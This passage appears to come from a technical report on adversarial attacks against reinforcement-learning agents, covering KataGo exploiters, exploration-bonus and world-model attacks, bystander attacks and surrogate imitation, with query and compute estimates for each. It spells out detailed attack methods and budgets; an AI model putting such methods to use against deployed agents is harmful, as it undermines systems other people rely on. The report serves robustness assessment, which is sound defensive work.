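The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much of this defensive training as the one from May 2023. Its developers had also added positions from the December attack to the training, which cut that exploiter's win rate from 65% to 3%. A new variant of the cyclic attack still beat the network, and it needed the least additional training of the three attacks. Tseng and colleagues think the December run was slow partly because it settled by chance on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. Luck of this kind can change the amount of training an attack needs several times over, so a single attack that fails or needs a lot of training is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

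The 293 GPU-days also exclude the compute used to train the exploiter that the attack started from. Counted from the original randomly initialized network, the May 2024 attack took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of the compute used to train the target. An assessor should work out both totals, because the larger applies to a newcomer and the smaller to an attacker who already has an exploiter for last year's version.

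Training against one flaw also left others open. Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the exploiter that did not yet use cyclic groups and found a different attack on the December 2023 network. It gets KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating the board stops KataGo from recapturing. After about 1,700 additional GPU-days, this exploiter won 91% of games at 512 search steps, but it did much worse against deeper search. Patches can also create flaws. While testing the rule against early passing, Wang and colleagues trained another exploiter that won by steering KataGo into positions where passing was the only good move.

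Tseng and colleagues then built a more thorough defense of their own. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest exploiter, then trained the exploiter against the improved KataGo. Training the exploiter took 5,114 GPU-days and training KataGo took 282, so blocking a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. The final exploiter still won 59% of games at 4,096 search steps and 42% at 65,536.

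They also attacked the finished defense as an outsider might, without using any of the versions from earlier rounds. Two exploiters trained this way won 81% and 91% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. This is the best sign in the study that defensive training combined with deeper search can increase the resources an attack needs. The defended program was still vulnerable at 4,096 steps, where the exploiter from the ninth round won most games against it.

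Changing the type of network didn't remove the flaw either. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network KataGo uses. It played at about the level of top human professionals. After 409 more GPU-days of training, a version of the cyclic exploiter won 78% of games against the new program at 65,536 search steps.

To compare such results, Tseng and colleagues define an agent's training-compute robustness as the least computing power needed to train an exploiter that reaches a chosen win rate while using no more computing per move than the target. For a 50% win rate, this is zero if the attacker has the weights, because a copy of the target wins half its games against the original. With gray-box access, it can't exceed the computing power needed to train the target, since the attacker could in principle train an equal. Experiments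 can only provide upper limits, because an attack that needs less computing power may always exist. The 3,671 GPU-days for the May 2024 network are one such limit, for a 75% win rate at 4,096 search steps.

### What an attacker gains from seeing inside the network

All the Go exploiters had gray-box access while they trained, so the Go studies don't reveal how much that access was worth in training. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, varied the attacker's access directly. They used a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 target agents and then trained four kinds of attacker against them, for 50 million time steps each:

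- The control attacker saw only the game.
- The output attacker also saw the target's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing.
- The activation attacker saw the game and the values in the last layer that the target computes before those outputs.
- The full attacker saw all of this.

All three attackers with extra information did better than the control, and chance is very unlikely to explain the differences (p-values of 0.006 for outputs, 0.00001 for activations and 0.00002 for everything). The two that saw activations did best. After 5 million steps they scored as well as the control did after 50 million, so they needed a tenth as many moves from the target. Casper and colleagues tested each attacker only against the control, so their statistics don't show how much activations add for an attacker who can already see the outputs.

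At every time step, these attackers also saw the target's internal state before choosing their own action, in a game where both sides act at once. Casper and colleagues included the target's action probabilities to give the attacker a glimpse of the near future. Part of the advantage may therefore come from anticipating the target's next action rather than from finding its weaknesses sooner. An attacker trained this way also needs the same view of the target's network during the real match, which is a much stronger requirement than needing it only during training.

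The advantage was smaller in another experiment, in which Casper and colleagues trained attackers to alter the activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, so that it produced toxic text. Attackers that could read the activations learned faster, but those that couldn't had caught up by the end of training. Both kinds could alter the activations, so neither was limited to black-box access.

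Wang and colleagues found that their finished exploiter could win a few games against other Go programs, whose networks it had never queried. But none of these studies trained a Go exploiter with play-only access, which is the comparison an operator would most like to have. Multiplying a million games by ten would not give a reliable estimate, because the factor of ten comes from football and compares attackers who read activations with attackers who only play. The Go exploiter never saw activations, but it could query KataGo's network about positions that hadn't occurred, which none of the football attackers could do.

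The million games are not a minimum for a play-only attacker either, because Wang and colleagues were not trying to use as few games as possible. Their exploiter succeeded even though it assumed that KataGo didn't search, which suggests that a rough imitation of the target might be good enough for looking ahead. Some exploiters still won some games without any search, but they had all learned with its help, so they show little about how hard it would be to learn without it. A direct test would repeat the training with the same targets and curriculum but no queries to KataGo's network during the exploiter's search, and count how many more games the exploiter needed. A second run without the curriculum's weaker opponents would show how much the number of games needed depends on them.

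## Attackers who can only play against the agent

An attacker who can only play against the agent has to learn from the episodes they play. They can't query it about hypothetical positions, which the Go exploiter did with its target billions of times.

### Training on wins and losses

Gleave and colleagues trained their exploiters this way. Each exploiter played the target in eight copies of the game at once and received a reward only at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. After every 16,384 steps, the training algorithm compared each action's outcome with the prediction of the exploiter's value function. It made actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, within a limit on how far one update could shift the policy. Twenty million steps, or about 1,200 updates, took around eight hours on four processor cores.

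Each step is one move by the target. Zheng and colleagues, who later attacked the same running game, give it a limit of 500 steps per episode, so 20 million steps is at least 40,000 episodes.

The targets were eleven ready-made agents in four simulated contests, and the attack worked much better on some than on others. In a penalty shootout, the exploiter played goalkeeper and, as in the running game, never stood up. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. Against two other sumo targets, the exploiters won only 62% and 45% of matches, less often than ordinary opponents did. The exploiters did badly in sumo between four-legged robots.

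The opponents that moved at random or lay limp show how often strange behavior wins by itself. They won less than 1% of episodes in sumo and in the running game, but 30% to 50% as goalkeepers in the shootout. A high win rate in the shootout is therefore weaker evidence that the exploiter learned anything about its target.

Gleave and colleagues also measured how far each opponent pushed the target's activations from their usual pattern. Random opponents caused activations almost as unusual as the exploiter did, but hardly ever won outside the shootout. Anyone who claims to have found a specific flaw should also test random opponents, which need no training and only a few hundred episodes.

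### Why this takes so many episodes

In most of these contests, an untrained exploiter moving at random almost never wins, so, like the untrained Go exploiter, it has little to learn from. When it does win, any of several hundred earlier moves might have been the cause. Gleave and colleagues discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a win 300 steps away counted about 5% as much as an immediate one. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these delays also make it harder to judge whether an attack is working.

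Standard training explores by adding random noise to each action. In a humanoid robot with many joints, this mostly produces twitches that tend to cancel out and rarely lead to a sustained new behavior such as kneeling.

The figure of 20 million steps also excludes repeated runs and tuning. Gleave and colleagues trained five exploiters against each target, using different random starting points (seeds), and kept the best. That makes 100 million steps per target, or 7% to 15% of the steps used to train the target itself. Before that, they tried 100 combinations of training settings on two of the games. If those trials ran to full length, they took at least another 2 billion steps, more than the training of any target. However, an attacker could tune the settings against a private practice agent and then use them against the deployed one.

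In Casper and colleagues' football experiment, an attacker who could read the target's activations needed a tenth as many moves to train an exploiter. An attacker who can only play against the target has to find other ways to use fewer queries.

### Rewarding exploration

One way is to reward the exploiter for exploring as well as for winning. Zheng and colleagues call their version IMAP. The exploiter maximizes

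J = J_attack + τ · J_bonus

where J_attack rises as the target fails more often, J_bonus measures exploration, and τ sets how much the exploration counts. They tested four bonuses:

- State coverage rewards the exploiter for reaching a wide spread of situations with its current policy.
- Policy coverage rewards it for reaching situations unlike any it has seen since training began.
- Risk rewards it for bringing the target close to a situation that is bad for the target. The default is the target's own starting position, since a runner that is still there has made no progress.
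- Divergence rewards it for acting differently from its own earlier policies.

To compute the two coverage bonuses, the algorithm measures how far a situation is from the most similar ones on record. A large distance means the situation is new. The exploiter therefore gets feedback from every episode, including the ones it loses, and the bonuses need no extra queries. They help only if the target's flaws lie in unfamiliar situations.

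A bonus can also distract the exploiter from winning. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues set τ = 1/(1 + λ), with λ starting at zero. If the exploiter's results get worse from one update to the next, λ rises, which reduces the weight on the bonus.

With the policy-coverage bonus and this adjustment, the exploiter won 83.91% of episodes in the running game. Gleave and colleagues' method won 59.64% when Zheng and colleagues ran it for the same number of steps. In the penalty shootout, the two methods won 56.96% and 47.02%. Gleave and colleagues had originally reported 86% in the running game, so the new method didn't beat the old one's best published result there, despite its large gain over the rerun. The older method's 47% in the shootout is within the range that random and limp goalkeepers achieved.

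The new exploiter in the running game learned to block the runner by stepping into its path, which is closer to how an ordinary opponent plays. This makes it a better blocker, but its play is weaker evidence of a flaw specific to this runner.

The bonus in these two-player games has one part for the exploiter's own situations and another for the target's. When Zheng and colleagues removed the target's part, the win rate in the running game fell back to about 60%. This suggests that the gain came from pushing the target into unfamiliar situations. (Their own text credits the exploiter's part, which is hard to square with their formula.)

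The biggest differences appeared in tasks where a single robot succeeds or fails only at the end. In these tasks, the attacker slightly alters the target's inputs instead of playing against it, so the step counts don't apply to an attacker that plays as an opponent, but the comparison between bonuses is still informative. The table shows the target's average score, where about 1 means it nearly always completes the task and 0 or less means it nearly always fails. SA-RL is an older attack without a bonus.

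| Task | No attack | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| Half-cheetah runner | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Robot arm reaching | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Against the walker, the risk bonus succeeded within 500,000 steps, while SA-RL had barely lowered the score after 5 million. The same bonus achieved nothing against the half-cheetah or the humanoid. Policy coverage did best on average, and Zheng and colleagues recommend trying it first and then the others. An attacker who follows that advice may need up to four full training runs, which offsets some of the reduction in training steps.

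### Learning a simulator

An attacker can also record real steps, train a model to predict what happens next, and practice inside the model. Huang and colleagues did this in SEBA, their attack on robots that act on camera images. A world model predicts the next image and reward. A critic learns to estimate how much reward the target will earn after seeing an altered image, and a third network learns to make the alterations that lower this estimate the most. For each real step, the attacker generates four simulated ones and trains on those as well.

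SEBA changes the pixels that the target sees by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Changing pixels gives an attacker more power than playing against the target, so SEBA's budget doesn't show how many episodes an opponent would need, though it does show which requirements a simulator can reduce. The last column gives the target's reward under attack in Cheetah Run, a running task where it earned 859 without an attack.

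| Attack | Environment steps in training | Target queries in training | Target queries per step of the attack | Reward left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEBA | 160,000 | 800,000 | 0 | 1.6 |
| OPTIMAL | 4 million | 4 million | 0 | 272 |
| PA-AD (white-box) | 4 million | 4 million | 0 | 147 |
| SimBA | None | None | 400 | 52 |
| Square | None | None | 202 | 183 |

On three Atari video games, SEBA used 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 target queries, while OPTIMAL and PA-AD each used 2 million steps and 2 million queries. PA-AD did more damage on these games, but it has access to the target's weights.

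The simulator did not reduce the number of target queries, because it predicts the robot's surroundings but not the target's actions. The attacker still queried the real target for its action at each of the 160,000 real steps and 640,000 imagined ones. The fivefold reduction in target queries came from the critic, which shows the attacker how to adjust an image, whereas OPTIMAL and PA-AD have to search about 21,000 pixel values by trial and error.

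The imagined steps also require the attacker to send the target images of situations that never happened, which an opponent can't do. Someone limited to play would need a simulator that also predicts the target's replies, which amounts to learning the combined process P′ from the start of this report. Imagined games would then use no queries, but the simulator would contain an imitation of the target that would be least reliable in the unfamiliar situations an exploiter tends to seek out.

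### Bystanders and critical moments

An attacker may not need to be the target's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that took no direct part in the target's task. In StarCraft II they were neutral units near a battle, and in a driving simulator they were other cars on the road. The target's win rate fell from 100% to 4% in a fight between single soldiers, from 95% to 8% in a fight between teams of eight, and from 100% to 12% on a highway. The StarCraft targets had trained among neutral units that moved at random, so they had already encountered bystanders that behaved oddly.

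A bystander sees only part of the environment and doesn't know the target's reward. Peng and colleagues therefore rewarded the attackers for damaging the target and delaying its task. They trained a network to estimate, from the attackers' partial view, how much each step contributed to the final result, which gave the attackers feedback at every step instead of once per episode. In the eight-soldier battle, one of the easier tasks for the target, two attackers trained this way needed 2 million episodes, compared with 18 million under a conventional reward. On the hardest map, all the rewards they compared worked about equally well.

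In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, write the exploiter's reward function. GPT-4o proposed four functions, and the researchers trained an exploiter on each. GPT-4o then picked the best function and used its results to write four more. After four rounds, the researchers trained an exploiter with the winning function. They then gave the exploiter extra reward in situations where a random action by the target would most hurt the target's chances.

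| Contest | Gleave and colleagues' method, rerun | Rewards written by GPT-4o | With critical moments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid sumo | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| Running game | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Penalty shootout | 68% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 53% | 60% |

Most of the improvement came from the new rewards, and critical moments added 4 to 7 points. The moments were well chosen. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the sumo target's actions with random ones at those moments, the target lost 88% of matches, compared with 68% when they did so at randomly chosen moments. An opponent can't override the target's actions, but it can try to make the target blunder at the critical moments.

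The search for a good reward also used queries. It took 16 training runs, and the instructions to GPT-4o for sumo mention 800 training epochs per run. If an epoch is one update of 2,048 steps, the search used about 26 million target moves before the main training began, which is more than Gleave and colleagues used in a single complete run. The instructions also let the reward code query the target for its action in slightly different situations, which goes beyond play-only access, but the final sumo reward didn't use that option.

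Other work tries to avoid testing every possible moment to attack. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a planner to predict when an attack would harm a team of agents the most, because measuring this at every step would take too many interactions. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained its attack on 40,000 recorded episodes from stand-in agents. On two Atari games, the attack worked about equally well whether the recordings came from one stand-in or three.

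### When a failed attack proves little

If an operator trains an exploiter against their own agent and it fails, the agent may still have a flaw that the run happened to miss. Suppose one training run in five would find the flaw. A single run misses it 80% of the time, and five runs all miss it 33% of the time. It takes 14 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. After five failed runs, the operator can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per run is below about 45%.

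Averages over several seeds can mislead for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can train several exploiters and use only the best, so the best run matters more to an operator than the typical one. But some of the best run's score will be luck, so the tester should measure it again on new episodes.

Small differences in how testers set up an attack may matter just as much. In the running game, Gleave and colleagues' method won 86% of games in the original paper, about 60% in Zheng and colleagues' rerun and 51% in Jiang and colleagues'. An ordinary blocker won 47%, so a tester who got 51% could easily have concluded that the runner had no special weakness.

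A win rate that stops rising may also mean that the attacker is stuck, as happened to the Go exploiter before its sudden improvement and to SA-RL against the walker. The two sumo exploiters that won less often than ordinary opponents are a clearer case, because better attacks on those targets existed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the four-legged robots were harder to exploit because the exploiter controlled fewer of the numbers that the target observed (15 instead of 24). But they had tuned their training settings on humanoid games, so the exploiters may instead have done worse because those settings suited the four-legged robots less well.

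A tester can tell a stuck attacker from a robust target by planting a known weakness in a copy of the agent and checking that the same attack finds it. Logging how many episodes the exploiter wins early on and whether it keeps reaching new situations also helps. If it never won and kept repeating a few behaviors, its failure is weak evidence that the target is robust.

Testing a defense requires a newly trained attacker. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against its exploiter, which cut the exploiter's win rate from 87% to around 10%. They then trained new exploiters against the improved runner, and these won at least as often as the original had, this time by tripping the runner. Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern with a defense called PATROL. The defended agent won 82% of its battles under the original attack but only 38% after the researchers changed the number of attackers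 and retrained them.

The test environment can also differ from the real one in important ways. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their driving simulator leaves out realistic physics and sensors. An exploit found in the simulator might depend on those simplifications, and testing there would not reveal any flaw in how a real car interprets its camera images.

The scoring rule can also change the result. In the original sumo game, a match was a tie if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, so the kneeling exploiter could win without contact. Its target had trained under the original rule, where falling untouched led only to a tie.

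A tester who has an exploiter that works in simulation can check it with little effort by playing it against the deployed agent. If it loses, the tester has ruled out only that exploiter as it stands, and further training against the deployed agent might still make it work.

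## Replacing the agent with an imitation trained on its answers

An attacker who wants to send fewer queries can train a surrogate to imitate the target agent and practice on that instead. A full attack of this kind has five steps:

1. Collect situations the target has faced and the action it took in each. These can come from recorded games, from playing the target or from an interface that accepts any input.
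2. Train a surrogate to predict the target's action in each situation.
3. Train an exploiter against the surrogate, which runs on the attacker's own hardware and answers any number of queries.
4. Play the exploiter against the real target.
5. Find the moves where the target and the surrogate disagreed, add those games to the data and go back to step 2.

The attacker needs the target only to collect data and to test the exploiter. If collection takes N target moves and each of k tests takes n, the attack uses N + kn target moves, however long the exploiter trains against the imitation.

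The surrogate needs roughly the same information the target had. This is easy in Go, where both players see the whole board. In poker, the target's action depends on cards that the attacker may never see. Without them, the surrogate can only learn an average of the target's play over the hands it might have held.

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its choices match the target's. Counting how often the two pick the same action works if the target always makes the same choice in the same situation, but it can mislead if the target chooses at random. The target from the start of this report plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. A perfect copy that makes its own random choices would match it in only 38% of rounds (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). For such a target, it is better to compare the surrogate's predicted probabilities with how often the target makes each move.

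### How small errors build up over an episode

A surrogate that matches the agent's action 99% of the time may still imitate it poorly over a whole game, because one wrong action can lead to situations its training data didn't cover, where it makes more mistakes.

Suppose an episode lasts T steps, the surrogate errs with probability ε at each step of the target's ordinary play, and every step that goes wrong costs 1 point. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and that mistake can spoil all the steps from t to the end. The expected cost is therefore at most

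ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra loss is about 5 points. It would be 0.1 points if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the extra loss is at most εT², where ε is the error rate and T is the number of steps, so doubling the length of the episode can quadruple the loss.

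The usual remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011). The surrogate plays, the attacker queries the target for what it would have done in the situations that came up, and the answers are used in the next round of training. The surrogate then loses about uTε more points than the target, where ε is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself and u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the target takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 2, the loss in the example above is 0.2 points instead of 5. If a single mistake can ruin the whole episode, u is close to T and the bound is quadratic in T again.

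DAgger requires the target's answers in situations the attacker chooses, so it suits gray-box access. An attacker who can only play against the real target is limited to running the current exploiter against it and recording its replies.

### How an exploiter finds the surrogate's mistakes

These bounds assume that the surrogate replaces the target at its normal task. An exploiter makes the problem worse because it steers games towards situations that the surrogate handles badly and that ordinary games may never reach.

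Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of position. The target blunders in one of them, and the surrogate reproduces that blunder but also blunders in ten others where the target plays well. The surrogate matches the target in 99% of the kinds of position, yet ten of the eleven weaknesses an exploiter could find in it don't exist in the target.

An attacker can often rule out a false weakness with a few games against the target. If five games are enough to show that an exploit fails, ruling out all ten takes 50. Missing a real weakness is more serious for the attacker. If the surrogate plays sensibly where the target blunders, no amount of practice on the surrogate will reveal the flaw. This is likely when the training data come from ordinary games, which contain few examples of the blunder.

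The surrogate can also go out of date as the exploiter improves. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, prove a bound for an imitator that trained against one version of the exploiter and now faces another. Its score on the imitation task falls short of the best possible by at most

2K · max_s √KL(old exploiter, new exploiter)

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the maximum is over all situations s. K grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, so this bound is also quadratic in the number of steps that matter. For a typical γ of 0.99, that factor is 10,000, so the bound is far too loose to predict an actual error rate. It does show that the imitation stays accurate if the exploiter changes slowly or the attacker keeps collecting new games.

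An assessor can calculate how closely the surrogate must match the target to guarantee that an exploit carries over. If the surrogate disagrees with the target on 1% of moves in the exploiter's games, and a game has 135 target moves (the estimate for the Go attack), only 0.99¹³⁵, or 26%, of games contain no disagreement. The exploiter's win rates against the two could then differ by up to 74 percentage points. To guarantee a difference below 10 points, the surrogate could disagree on at most about one move in 1,300.

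Few attackers would need such a guarantee. Most disagreements between the imitation and the agent don't decide a game, and an attacker can find out more quickly whether the exploit works by playing a few games against the target. An imitation's low fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe.

### Imitations used to alter the target's inputs

Much of the early evidence comes from experiments in which the attacker slightly changes what the target observes instead of playing against it, but they still show how much data an imitation needs.

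Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, attacked agents that balance a pole on a moving cart, one of the simplest tasks in reinforcement learning. They trained three targets with different algorithms and recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 of each target's moves; 5,000 moves is about ten full episodes of 500 steps each. They trained an imitation on each set of recordings and used its weights to calculate small changes to the input that would alter the imitation's action. They then gave the same changed inputs to the real target. The table shows the share of steps at which the target's action changed too.

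| Target's training algorithm | 1,000 moves recorded | 2,500 moves | 5,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.7% | 16% | 35% |
| A2C | 4% | 30% | 31% |
| PPO2 | 15% | 23% | 35% |

More data helped the attacker in every case, but the first 1,000 moves helped about 20 times as much against one target as against another. An operator who tested only the DQN agent might have concluded that a limit of 1,000 moves offered protection.

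In a second attack, Behzadan and Hsu trained an agent to choose when to interfere, using the imitation to estimate which action would hurt the target most. The attack lowered the targets' scores by at least 477 of a possible 500 points with an average of 6 to 11 interventions per episode, even when the imitation had learned from only 1,000 moves. For two of the three targets, the attack needed the fewest interventions at 1,000 moves, although Behzadan and Hsu conclude that attacks become less efficient with less data. They also assumed that every attempt to force an action succeeded. As written, the training procedure queries the real target whenever the attacker doesn't interfere. The 1,000 to 5,000 queries in the table cover only the data for the imitation, so the second attack used more.

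In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019) trained a surrogate using gray-box access to the target. For each input, the target returned a value for every possible action, and the surrogate learned to match the probabilities those values implied. In a driving simulator, attacks calculated on this surrogate reduced the target's reward more than attacks calculated on a separately trained driver, whether or not the surrogate had the same network structure as the target.

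Xiao and colleagues also estimated the effect of each pixel by querying the target directly. This took 14,112 network evaluations per video frame, two for each pixel. A more selective method needed between about 1,200 and 6,000. A surrogate needs no target queries per frame once it is trained, so its advantage grows with the length of the attack. For example, a surrogate trained on a million answers would use fewer queries in total than the per-pixel method after 71 frames, and fewer than the selective method at its lowest query count after about 810.

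### Forecasting the target's next move

Two later attacks use an imitation to help an exploiter that plays as an ordinary opponent. In both, the exploiter still plays all its training games against the real target.

In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) train two extra networks. One predicts what the target will observe after the exploiter's next action, and the other imitates the target by predicting how it will respond. These predictions let the attacker estimate the effect of an action before trying it. The exploiter earns a bonus for actions that change the target's response a lot while changing what it observes very little. The bonus is weighted more heavily when the imitation's gradients suggest that the target is reacting strongly to the exploiter.

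In the running game, this exploiter won about 60% of episodes, compared with about 50% for Gleave and colleagues' method. In a simulated game of Pong, the figures were 100% and 90%. The improvement in the running game depended on the timing of the bonus. With a constant weight, the exploiter did no better than the older method, and with random weights it won only about 40% of episodes.

The new method also reached a 50% win rate with fewer target moves, needing 11 million instead of 20 million in the running game and 1 million instead of 1.3 million in Pong. The running-game figures probably exaggerate the reduction. The older method leveled off just above 50% there, and when a curve is almost flat, a small difference in win rate can look like a large difference in the number of moves needed.

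Wu and colleagues update the imitation after every batch of games, so it always trains on situations that the current exploiter reaches. This avoids much of the problem with ordinary data, but it means the imitation can only reduce the number of games needed against the target, not eliminate them.

Bui and colleagues give the exploiter the imitator's prediction of the target's next action as an extra input. They train the imitator alongside a second network that learns to distinguish the imitator's actions from the target's, and the imitator learns to produce actions that this network misclassifies as the target's. In another version, the imitator is also rewarded when the exploiter does badly, so it becomes a somewhat stronger player than the target. The table gives win rates over 1,000 games. The second column shows an earlier method that rewards the exploiter for its own gains and for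 the target's losses. Bui and colleagues build on that reward, so this method is the fairest comparison.

| Contest | Gleave and colleagues' method, rerun | Earlier method without an imitator | With an imitator | With a stronger imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty shootout | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Running game | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Humanoid sumo | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Four-legged sumo | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

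The imitator doubled the exploiter's win rate in humanoid sumo, helped a little in the shootout and made no useful difference in the other two games. In the running game, the plain imitator made the exploiter worse. The stronger imitator did better in both the running game and the shootout, so the most faithful imitation isn't always the most useful.

To test how much the forecast mattered, Bui and colleagues hid the target from the trained exploiters but still gave them the forecast. In humanoid sumo, the win rate with the plain imitator fell only from 73% to 69%, while the earlier method's fell from 36% to 1%. The plain imitator's forecast evidently gave the exploiter most of the information it needed about its opponent.

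This experiment compares final win rates after each exploiter had apparently trained for about 35 million steps, so it doesn't establish how many queries an imitator saves. To work that out, an attacker would need to know how soon each method reached a given win rate.

### Copying without the environment, and copying teams

An attacker may be able to query the policy that controls a machine without having the machine or a simulator of it. *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) describes a way to copy a policy in this situation, without even knowing the normal range of its inputs. The attacker guesses which inputs are realistic, queries the policy on them and trains a copy on its answers. The method then adjusts the guess using the finding that a policy is harder to imitate on inputs like those it receives in real use.

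This helps collect data, but an attacker would still need some version of the environment to train an exploiter by trial and error. The attacker must also be able to submit any input, which someone limited to ordinary play can't do.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends imitation to teams of agents. Its attack, AdapAM, trains a stand-in for each member of the team. At each step, a separate policy picks one member and a harmful action for it to take. AdapAM then uses the weights of that member's stand-in to calculate a small change to the member's observations that should produce the action.

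AdapAM cut the target team's win rate from 100% to 0% in two StarCraft battles and two football scenarios with fewer than ten agents. In the two largest battles, the team still won 22% and 28% of the time. A simpler attack that added random noise to every team member's observations, without imitation, also reduced the win rate to 0% in three of the four smaller scenarios and did better than AdapAM in the two largest battles. AdapAM was stealthier, since its changes were less than half as large as the simpler attack's in most scenarios and it altered only one agent at a time.

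Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the team's moves they used to train the stand-ins, or how closely the stand-ins matched the team. The policy that chooses whom to attack also trains against the real team, and the attacker can override team members' actions during that training. An outsider attacking a deployed team would rarely have that much control.

### How much does a surrogate add?

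Researchers disagree about whether surrogates are worth the trouble. Zheng and colleagues, whose exploration bonus doesn't use one, describe the improvement from Wu and colleagues' surrogate as marginal. They compare the 60% win rate that Wu and colleagues reported in the running game with the 59% they got themselves from direct training.

That comparison mixes results from two laboratories. Win rates from direct training in this game have varied so much across laboratories that a gap of a few points between papers means very little. Within Wu and colleagues' experiments, the surrogate added about 10 points.

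Zheng and colleagues have better reason to doubt that a surrogate is the best way to improve an attack on this target, since their exploiter won 84% of the time without one. Bui and colleagues' results also suggest that forecasting adds little in the running game, although it adds a lot in sumo. This may be because a sumo wrestler has to react to its opponent's movements throughout the match, whereas a blocker mainly has to find an effective position. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

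The disagreement is also mostly about win rates, but an assessor needs to know how many queries an attack takes. None of these experiments trained an opponent only against a surrogate and then tested it on the real target, though that version of the attack would save the most queries. The input-altering attacks come closest, but a change to one step's observation transfers much more easily than a strategy that must work for a whole game.

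### Imitating KataGo

The Go attack would be a good test of this approach, because its exploiter needed gray-box access to look ahead with KataGo's network. "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" suggests that an attacker without that access could train an imitation of KataGo and use it in the search instead. According to the paper, learning the imitation from scratch would probably take more than the tens of millions of steps used by attacks in simulated robot control.

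That might not add much to the total. The original attack's training games already included about 136 million moves by the target, and each could also serve as an example for the imitation. Early on, the exploiter would have to search with a poor imitation, unless the attacker first collected ordinary KataGo games to train it.

It is harder to say whether the imitation would learn the mistakes that an exploiter could use. KataGo's moves in ordinary games reveal little about how it handles the large circular groups that the exploiter attacks. The imitation might still misjudge those groups on its own, since a Go program with a different type of network had a similar weakness. If it judged them correctly, the exploiter would have to find the weakness by chance in games against KataGo itself before the imitation could learn it.

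The imitation would also learn less from each move in a real game than from a network evaluation. The imitation might not need to be exact, since the original exploiter's model of KataGo left out KataGo's search, but that doesn't show how rough an imitation could be and still work.

### When a surrogate saves queries

A surrogate is most valuable to an attacker who can reuse it. Suppose that direct training takes D target moves per exploiter, building a surrogate takes N, and testing and correcting each exploiter trained on it takes n. For m exploiters, the surrogate uses fewer target moves if

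N + m·n < m·D, or m > N / (D − n)

Suppose D is 20 million, N is 30 million and n is half a million. Training one exploiter would take 30.5 million moves with the surrogate and 20 million without it. Training five would take 32.5 million with it and 100 million without it.

An attacker might realistically train five exploiters even for one attack, since Gleave and colleagues report results for the best of five. With a good surrogate, the attacker could tune the settings and train all five without querying the target. Published query counts for a single successful run therefore understate how many queries a surrogate could save.

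The calculation assumes that exploits found on the surrogate work on the target after modest correction. If they don't, the attacker can continue training on the target, but the moves spent on the surrogate may be wasted.

An imitation needs fewer queries when the target's policy is simple, as the pole-balancing agents show, or when the attacker has recorded games or an interface that returns probabilities. Direct training is likely to be more efficient for a single attack on a complicated agent, especially if the agent's actions depend on information the attacker can't see. Frequent updates also favor direct training if they change the agent's behavior enough to make an old imitation useless, though an attacker can often retrain the imitation instead of starting again.

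An operator can estimate how much access an attacker would need against a particular agent by carrying out the attack on a private copy. The operator trains surrogates on increasing amounts of data (1,000 moves, then 10,000, then 100,000), trains exploiters against each surrogate, and measures how well they do against the real agent. The operator should count every move obtained from the agent, including those used to test and correct the exploiters, and check how closely each surrogate matches the agent in the exploiters' games as well as in ordinary ones. If a surrogate matches the agent only in ordinary games, collecting more of those games probably won't help, and the next round of data should come from the exploiters' games.

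## Attacks prepared without querying the target

An attacker needs the target's answers to build a surrogate, but may not need them if a similar agent already exists. An exploit developed on one agent can transfer to another that has the same weakness. Similar agents often share weaknesses because developers working on the same task tend to choose similar training methods, data and network architectures.

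### Early tests on Atari games

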